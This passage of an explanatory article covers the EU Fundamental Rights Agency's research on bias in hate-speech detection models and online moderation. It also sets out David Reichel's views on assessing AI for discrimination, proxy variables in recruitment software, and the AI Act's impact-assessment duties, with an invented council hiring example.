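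In Italian, "I am Muslim" and "I am Christian" scored higher in the feminine, while "I am Jewish" scored higher in the masculine. FRA suggests that this may reflect real differences in how people express hatred online. Across all the harmless Italian sentences, however, the direction of the gender bias depended on the model. The simple model flagged 44% for both genders. The model with word embeddings flagged 63% of sentences with masculine terms and 55% of those with feminine terms, while BERT flagged 27% of the masculine and 40% of the feminine sentences. The German models showed the same pattern.

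The researchers also checked whether dialect affected how often the models wrongly flagged posts. They used a tool that estimates how likely a post is to be in African American English, and divided the harmless English posts into three groups by this likelihood. All three models wrongly flagged posts in the highest-likelihood group most often. BERT, for example, flagged 5.6% of those posts and 3.3% of posts in the lowest-likelihood group. FRA does not claim to have proved bias against Black writers, because the tool is unreliable on short texts and the data did not include the writers' ethnic origin. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, which makes the finding more credible.

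The English models classified 93% to 94% of ordinary posts correctly, but only 70% to 76% of the invented sentences. The German word-embedding model classified only 48% of ordinary posts correctly, and its results varied considerably when the researchers retrained it, so the German averages are less reliable. Comparisons between languages are also risky because the training posts came from different sources and had been collected and labelled for different purposes. The Italian scores therefore do not show that Italians are more hostile to Muslims than Germans are.

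The harm from such errors depends on how a platform uses the scores. If trained staff read every flagged post before acting, a high false positive rate mainly gives them more work, but if the platform deletes posts automatically, people have posts removed for mentioning their religion.

BERT dates from 2018 and was no longer new when FRA published the report. The percentages apply only to the nine models in the experiment, not to the much larger language models of 2026. Anyone with access to a current model can still repeat the test with the same sentences and compare the scores.

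### What platforms leave online

*Online content moderation* (2023) examined posts that were still online after moderation on real platforms, rather than models built for research. A consortium led by RAND Europe, a research institute, did much of the work. It used keywords that might indicate hatred to collect almost 350,000 posts and comments from Reddit, Telegram, X and YouTube between January and June 2022. The study covered Bulgaria, Germany, Italy and Sweden. As RAND Europe's *Online hatred in the EU* explains, it looked at hatred of women and people of African descent in all four countries, of Jews in Germany and Sweden, and of Roma in Bulgaria and Italy.

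Human coders then read about 400 randomly chosen posts from each country and decided whether they were hateful. Coders and legal experts examined a smaller sample in more detail. In its press release, *Online hate*, FRA reports that 53% of 1,500 posts were hateful even though they had already been through the platforms' moderation. Direct harassment made up 47% of the hateful posts.

With a simple search for words that suggest hatred, the researchers found a lot of hateful material that moderation had not removed. The 53% applies only to posts that this search returned and that the platforms had not already deleted, so it measures neither the share of all posts that are hateful nor the share of hate speech that moderation misses. The coders also used a broad definition of hatred and, as FRA's project page states, the study did not assess whether posts were illegal, so platforms may have been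 entitled to leave some of them up.

Women were the main targets on every platform and in every country studied. There were almost three times as many hateful posts about them as about people of African descent, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WDEZ. The study covered both groups in all four countries, which makes this comparison fairer than one with Jews or Roma, but it still depends on which keywords the researchers chose for each group. The study did not include Facebook and Instagram because FRA could not get access to their data.

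## What he argues about AI and how he would assess it

Reichel's public position on AI has changed little since 2020. In December of that year, when FRA published *Getting the future right*, he warned the news agency AFP that people might be "blindly adopting new technologies without assessing their impact". He made the same point on 23 June 2025 in a talk at the Internet Governance Forum, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #245 Advancing Equality and Inclusion in AI* (2025). By then he was also recommending a method of assessment.

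Reichel prefers to argue about particular uses of AI because, according to his slides for a July 2024 talk in Luxembourg, the field is so broad that debate about it had become generic and abstract. The slides also distinguish ethics from rights, which are legal obligations. A company can write its own ethical code but can't exempt itself from discrimination law. Looking at one use at a time has a drawback. If many employers buy the same recruitment software, an applicant it rates badly may lose out everywhere, and an assessment by a single employer is unlikely to pick this up.

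In his blog post *The ethical engineer*, Reichel responds to newspaper stories about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. He writes that "one should not believe the hype", but adds that machine learning has made major advances. He is commenting on the press coverage, not making a forecast. He does not mention catastrophic risk from AI in the 2020 interview, the 2025 talk or his slides of 2024 and 2026, so his view on it cannot be determined from them.

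### Neutral machines and efficient ones

In the 2025 talk, Reichel recalled that FRA had interviewed travellers at EU border crossings in 2015 about automated gates. Most, he said, welcomed the gates because they thought many border guards discriminated and a machine would be neutral. He said many examples since then had proved them wrong.

He gave no figures and was speaking ten years later, so his "majority" is weaker evidence than a published percentage would be. His examples of biased AI also came from systems other than the gates. The story therefore shows what travellers expected, but not whether the gates treat them worse than guards do, since a gate with some bias could still be fairer than a prejudiced guard.

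His explanation of how machines become biased has better support. Police records may reflect racial profiling. Early face recognition worked badly on black and female faces because developers had trained it on white male ones. Developers may also build on a ready-made language model that contains biases, as FRA found when it tested speech detection.

Reichel sees biases in a system as an opportunity to learn "where society is going wrong". He argued that if recruitment software prefers men, this reflects existing practice. But some biases come from how a system is built, so a skewed result is a reason to look for the cause before drawing conclusions about society. The face recognition problem came from the developers' choice of photographs, and in FRA's policing simulation the model distorted its predictions even when the crime records were accurate. Reichel would probably accept this qualification,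 because his 2024 slides list the machine learning model as a source of bias in its own right.

He also said that developers and users of AI almost always gave efficiency as their reason for using it, and very rarely said they wanted fairer decisions. He considers efficiency a good reason to use AI, but not enough to justify interfering with fundamental rights. This is close to the legal position under the Charter, which allows limits on rights only if they are necessary and proportionate, and serve a recognised general interest or protect other people's rights.

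Speed can still matter legally, because the right to good administration includes a decision within a reasonable time. A benefits office with a long backlog therefore has a better argument than an employer who wants to spend less on recruiters. The evidence about motives is also fairly thin. In his March 2026 slides, Reichel supports the point about motives with the same two anonymous quotations he used in 2024, and FRA's interview samples are small.

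### Why deleting gender or ethnicity is not enough

In the 2020 interview with AFP, Reichel warned against the belief, common among FRA's interviewees, that a system can't discriminate if its data leave out gender and ethnic origin. Other information can be closely correlated with a protected characteristic and so act as a proxy for it.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply for a job, and the software rejects anyone with a career break of more than a year. If 10 of the men and 40 of the women have had such a break, 90 men and 60 women get through. The software never used gender, so deleting gender from the data would leave the results the same but prevent the employer from seeing the difference.

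FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study based mainly on interviews, includes several companies' accounts of how they tried to deal with proxies. One user of recruitment software had replaced home addresses with the distance to the workplace. This hides the neighbourhood, but distance may itself be a proxy for social class in a city where poorer people live on the outskirts.

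An expert on recruitment described a more systematic check, trying to predict applicants' gender from the rest of their profile. If the prediction works, the profile still contains proxies for gender. The expert warned that removing one bias can increase others, and that fairness is especially hard to ensure for small groups, such as women from a migrant background. Some proxies are also relevant to the job, such as work experience, which is closely related to age.

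But an employer can't measure a difference between groups without knowing who belongs to each. A Dutch official quoted on Reichel's 2024 slides said it is impossible to check for profiling based on sensitive data without having that data. A company that makes and uses recruitment AI described this to FRA as a "paradox".

Data protection law has stricter rules for ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation than for sex and age, so the difficulty is greater for those three. This may be why interviewees in recruitment concentrated on gender, age and nationality. One provider used nationality to test for ethnic bias because CVs often leave out ethnicity, but admitted it was a poor substitute. Nationality misses immigrants who have naturalised, a problem Reichel knew from the German registers in his work on immigrant surveys.

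Article 10 of the AI Act resolves part of the conflict by letting providers process sensitive data, under strict conditions, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But the data still have to exist, and an expert pointed out to FRA that companies can't force people to disclose them. Applicants are also usually in contact with the employer, not the provider.

### The assessment, applied to a recruitment tool

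A fundamental rights impact assessment is a structured check of which rights an AI system may harm and how to prevent that, made before the system is used. Reichel said in the 2025 talk that many people find this very complicated but that it is "not that difficult to do". In his March 2026 slides, he divides the assessment into five parts. FRA covers much the same content in four steps, with the right to a remedy included in the third.

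In an invented example, a city council expects 1,000 applications for office jobs, 500 from men and 500 from women. It wants software to rank them so that its recruiters need to read only the top 100.

1. Describe the system and its purpose. The council records what the software does, how it works, which data the provider trained it on and how recruiters will use the ranking. Reichel's 2024 slides add the legal basis, accuracy for different groups, the most influential predictors and the harm from each kind of error. Here, an unsuitable applicant on the shortlist wastes an interview, while a suitable one in 101st place loses the chance of a job.
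2. Identify the people affected. These are all the applicants, but the council should consider separately those whom the software might misjudge, such as older or disabled people, parents returning to work and people with foreign qualifications.
3. Go through the rights one by one, and prevent or reduce the harm to each. Reichel starts with privacy, so the council checks whether the software uses information about private life that it has no right to use. He then turns to discrimination, which he calls "the big block", and looks first for protected characteristics and then for proxies. Suppose a trial run shortlists 60 men and 40 women, or 12% of the men and 8% of the women. The council has to find out why. If the software marks people down for career breaks, the council can ask the provider to change this and then repeat the trial. It also considers other rights, such as the freedom to choose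 an occupation, and estimates how severe and how likely the remaining harm is for each.
4. Make a final assessment. The council decides whether it really needs the software and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A few questions about essential qualifications might reduce the pile just as well.
5. Provide a remedy. The council tells applicants that software ranks them and where they can complain. It also has to be able to explain a ranking, so that a rejected applicant can challenge it in court.

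The third step is the hardest. If 150 of the men and 100 of the women met the requirements of the job, and everyone on the shortlist was among them, the software shortlisted 40% of the qualified applicants of each sex. The shortlist is then unequal by one measure and equal by another. A user of recruitment AI told FRA that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". The council has to decide which measure matters and whether the requirements themselves are fair.

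Human review alone would not solve the problem either. Recruiters who read only the top 100 applications may notice an unsuitable person, but they never see a suitable one in 400th place. The council could also have them read a random sample of the other 900. Many of the people FRA interviewed relied on human oversight as a safeguard, though reviewers may trust the software too much or be biased themselves.

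### What the AI Act requires

In this example the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer, and each has its own assessment to make.

| | Article 9: risk management | Article 27: fundamental rights impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Providers of high-risk AI | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
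| When | Throughout the system's life | Before use, with updates if something changes |
| What it covers | Known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, including from foreseeable misuse, and measures against them | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system, who is affected, specific risks, human oversight, and what to do if harm occurs |
| Who learns of it | Mostly the provider itself, which checks its own compliance | The supervisory authority, plus a summary in a public EU database, except in areas such as policing and asylum |

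Article 27 does not cover most private employers. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system under Article 27, but normally not its hiring software, although the Act lists recruitment as high-risk. For that software, the bank would have to rely largely on the provider's work under Article 9. Providers that choose to follow technical standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are presumed to comply with the law.

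A provider can also take a system out of the high-risk category if it only performs a minor task, such as preparatory work. This exception, known as the filter, does not apply to systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants should not qualify. Other cases are less clear. Software that identifies an asylum seeker's dialect may look like preparation for an official's decision, but an expert told FRA that if it gets the dialect wrong, the applicant will seem to be lying. FRA wants the filter to be read narrowly because providers decide for themselves whether it applies.

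Reichel's slides of March 2026 use the original Act's dates: August 2026 for the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The European Commission had already proposed changes on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to support competitiveness, so anyone planning for compliance would need to check the slides against the Act as amended. FRA had finished its interviews and findings before the proposal, but its director, Sirpa Rautio, wrote in her foreword that changes should not endanger rights and that companies and authorities should prepare regardless of delays.

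In the 2025 talk, Reichel argued that assessment leads to better AI, because AI that discriminates is not innovative, efficient or sustainable. He was answering the main argument for simpler rules, which is that compliance is costly. FRA also maintains that regulation does not hamper innovation.

FRA's interviews only partly support this. Some companies expected the Act to drive out careless competitors, and an expert who assesses AI systems said that many clients ask for checks the law does not require. But one provider said it had not developed internal guidelines because its customers showed too little interest in rights, and an interviewee in public benefits complained of "drowning" in well-meaning rules. FRA did not measure costs, so it has not shown that assessment pays for itself. The stronger argument for assessment is that without it, the harm from a bad system falls on rejected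 applicants.

### What FRA found in practice

For the 2025 study, FRA drew on 38 interviews held in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviewees were 11 providers, 10 deployers, five people from organisations that were both, and 12 experts. They discussed AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Eighteen members of the public also gave their views in interviews or small groups.

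Reichel announced the report in his 2025 talk, but a colleague, van der Have (2025), presented it that December in a set of slides, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*.

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. As in FRA's 2020 study, they mostly checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. They were more aware of discrimination than the earlier interviewees, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments. The rules for high-risk AI did not yet apply, so the interviewees were not breaking them.

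FRA also reports that nobody from a provider or deployer in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. These findings partly reflect how familiar people were with legal terms. Several people in education did worry that software might misjudge a child's reading, which is a risk to the right to education even if they didn't name it.

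It is more worrying that people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it used no personal data, which is not the test in the Act. In another case, a user of software that predicts prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias, while an expert said the software seemed to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. FRA does not name the system, so readers can't check who is right.

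Many interviewees asked for a template or questionnaire, like the one FRA has helped develop for Article 27. But the user of the prison software could truthfully write "audited, no bias found" on such a form. FRA cites a Dutch pilot of a similar assessment in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to carry it out.

Reichel is right that the outline is simple, but it is hard to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. FRA found little evidence about which safeguards work, and it does not report any trial of its own four steps. A completed form therefore shows that someone has considered the questions, but not that the system is fair.

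FRA concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise. Article 77 of the Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documentation on high-risk systems, and in some situations they can ask for technical tests. Bodies with staff who can use these powers could find errors that a questionnaire misses.

Observation is another way to avoid relying on what users say about their own systems. FRA planned to use it in a study of remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a police database. Reichel's 2024 slides list interviews, observation and small surveys as the study's methods, and mention cooperation with Europol, the EU's police agency.

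In June 2025 he expected the report later that year, but FRA's publication calendar (2026) listed it for the third quarter of 2026. The report covers seven countries and calls for controls before police start using these systems, according to Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles*, a trade press article of 15 October 2026.
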